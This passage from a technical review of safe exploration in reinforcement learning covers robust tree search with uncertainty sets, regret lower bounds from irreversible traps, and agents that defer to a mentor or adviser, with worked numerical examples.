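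Data can help set the radius, but they do not solve the problem of zeros. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* gives a standard formula for choosing a radius so that, with many observations, the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.001 and the designer has 1,000 observations. There is a 37% chance that none of them is a disaster. If none is, the estimated probability is zero, and a KL set around that estimate excludes the true distribution at any radius.

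A total-variation set avoids this, but it can make an agent take greater risks with dangers it already knows. Suppose the designer of the correct rare-tiger model allows for an unknown disaster with a loss of 10,000 and a probability of up to 0.001 at every step, including steps spent listening. Each step now lowers the expected return by about 10, which penalizes long plans. The best of the earlier listening rules becomes the one that opens the right door at a lead of one, and it meets the known tiger once in 570 runs instead of once in 18,000. If the designer knows that listening is harmless, the set should exclude models in which the disaster can happen during listening.

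### Robust tree search with guaranteed bounds

*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, October 2026) combined robust planning with the deterministic bounds that Barenboim and Indelman developed for a known model. Massas and Indelman describe their guarantees as the first of this kind for robust online planning. Their planner, CAR-MCTS, uses the bounds to choose, discard and certify actions in the same way, but it draws each next state from the nominal model. After each simulation, it updates the value and both bounds of every action along the path under the worst model in the set. If time runs out before the bounds determine the best action, it takes the action with the highest robust value in the tree.

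The worst model in a total-variation set is easy to find. The planner sorts the possible next states by value and moves probability from the best to the worst until it reaches the set's radius. It treats all unsampled states as one additional state.

The first theorem applies to any fixed policy. Let V be its true robust value and V̂ the part that comes from futures in the tree. If the lowest reward per step, r_min, is at most zero and the highest, r_max, is at least zero, then

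r_min · u ≤ V − V̂ ≤ r_max · u

where u is the largest total probability, added up over the remaining steps, that any model in the set places outside the tree. If 0.1% is missing at each of five steps and the worst reward is −10,000, the policy could be worth up to 50 points less than V̂. A second theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable robust value, but requires a rectangular set.

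Both theorems assume that the agent can see the state, that rewards have known limits and that the nominal probabilities are explicit. The planner therefore could not handle the hidden tiger without further work.

Massas and Indelman tested CAR-MCTS on Frozen Lake, a grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal without slipping into holes. On a 16 by 16 grid, the true slip probability was 0.05, while the planner's nominal model assumed values between 0.01 and 0.6. With a lookahead of 11 steps, CAR-MCTS stayed close to the maximum return up to an assumed probability of 0.5, while an ordinary tree search and an earlier robust one deteriorated sharply. CAR-MCTS took 5 to 6 milliseconds per decision whether the grid had a hundred cells or a million, but the earlier robust search slowed from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds. In many of the settings, CAR-MCTS could prove that its chosen action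 was optimal in nearly all runs with 500 or more simulations.

These results provide little evidence about disasters that the model leaves out. Massas and Indelman restricted their total-variation sets to outcomes that the nominal model already allowed, which removes the main advantage of total variation for this purpose. They also adjusted the radius to the known difference between the two models, which a designer could not do in practice. In the main comparison, falling into a hole earned a reward of 0 and reaching the goal earned 3, and most of the nominal models overstated the risk of slipping.

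### Is safe exploration just learning with low regret?

Whoever specifies an uncertainty set has to know roughly what could go wrong. Without that knowledge, an agent would have to learn which actions are ruinous. Researchers usually measure a learner by its regret, which is the expected return of the best policy for its environment minus the learner's own expected return. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step approaches zero.

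Low total regret is a reasonable goal for safe exploration, provided that regret includes everything the agent loses after a mistake. A catastrophe then adds so much regret that a learner must avoid it to keep the total low, while still exploring enough to do well later. People in online discussions sometimes conclude that safe exploration is not a special problem, but defining the goal this way does not guarantee that any learner can reach it.

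*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a counterexample with two actions. In one world, action a earns 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second world, the effects are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before it first acts.

Suppose the agent chooses action a with probability x and has 1,000 steps ahead of it. Its expected regret is about 1,000(1 − x) in the first world and 1,000x in the second, so it is at least 500 in one of them. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of steps, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both worlds. The first action determines the outcome of every later step, and the agent learns which world it is in only by taking that action.

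With a third action, an agent can be safe and still have high regret. If waiting earns 0.5 per step and reveals nothing, an agent that always waits never enters the trap, but its regret over 1,000 steps is also 500. When the environment resets, a learner can have sublinear regret even though the number of disasters rises without limit. A learner that met the tiger 1,000 times in a million episodes would lose an average of 10 points per episode. If the number of meetings grew with the square root of the number of episodes, that average would fall toward zero.

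Some definitions of regret hide the problem because they compare the agent in each episode with the best policy available given what it has already done. An agent in a trap then has no further regret, since no policy could do better from there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter if they work for sufficiently general environments.

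*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways around the impossibility into three groups. Researchers can assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge of the dangers, or let it ask for help. Robust planning belongs to the second group.

### An agent that assumes the worst and defers to a mentor

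Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, argue that robust planning methods do not cover new kinds of failure. They assume roughly accurate probabilities for every state, and an agent could learn these only by visiting the failure states it should avoid. Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world models and updates it with everything it observes. At each step it collects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected return across these models is highest.

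Such an agent would explore very little, so it can let a mentor choose its action. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is in the set of models and that the mentor's policy is in a similar set. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the rewards the agent actually receives always stay above some positive minimum. Under these conditions, they prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero.

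The safety theorem also requires the set to contain every world model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and the event in question must be simple enough for a program within similar limits to recognise. For an event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent itself ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the prior probability of a particular rival model. This model matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the rival. If β is high enough, the rival stays among the models that the agent considers, and causing E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers.

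If nobody has opened the right door, the agent leaves it closed until the mentor opens it, even if nobody has told the agent about tigers. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w_E is one in 100,000, a 5% limit on the probability requires a β of 0.9999995. The agent's caution also makes it avoid harmless or useful novelties, and the theorem doesn't protect against a disaster that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

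Ebtekar and Cohen simplify the design in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026). Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, although actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times. They prove that simple unprecedented events happen first under a mentor, and they give a rate of improvement, which the 2020 paper lacked. The number of steps at which the agent is clearly worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than about the two-thirds power of the total number of steps.

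However, the mentor has to remain available for a long time. Under the theorem's schedule, with a discount factor of 0.95, a mentor is still in control about a third of the time after a million steps. The performance result also compares the agent with mentors who start from wherever the agent has ended up, so it would not reflect an earlier fall into a trap. The separate safety theorem has to rule that out.

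### Delegating actions to an adviser

Kosoy's method includes the loss from traps in its regret. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing a possible environment with a possible adviser, and one of them is true. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see the state. Under every hypothesis, the adviser never enters a trap and, with probability above some ε, takes an action that is optimal in the long run. The adviser can therefore be bad at the task, as long as it avoids traps and occasionally takes a good action.

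The agent samples a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed interval. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe. If the adviser would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent delegates the step and observes what the adviser does. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability becomes very small.

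In the two-action example, the agent delegates its first step. The adviser takes a in the first world and b in the second, so the agent immediately learns which action is safe.

Kosoy proves that for an effective horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor, the regret grows as h to the power of 3/4 and the number of delegations as h to the power of 1/4. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these are 1,000 and 10, before constant factors. The agent can still fall into a trap, because it may wrongly drop the true hypothesis. A regret of 1,000 out of 10,000 is compatible with a 10% chance of losing everything at the start. The constant also grows with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, the horizon must exceed about a million steps before the bound is smaller than the regret from total ruin, even if every other factor is 1.

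Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, because a real agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Their agent asks a mentor for help when a state is too different from any it has seen, and otherwise applies what it learned in similar states. They prove that the agent's regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then acts separately, so it includes the losses from any trap that the agent enters and the mentor would have avoided. The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complex. If n numbers describe a state, regret over T steps grows as T to the power of (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the average loss per step after a million steps is 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.53 for n = 10.

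*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes an agent that learns without a mentor. The agent may abstain when an input looks unfamiliar, and it learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. Its expected regret is sublinear when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. This approach requires prior knowledge that abstaining is safe. The agent in the rare-tiger problem could abstain by listening, but an aircraft on a collision course cannot safely do nothing.
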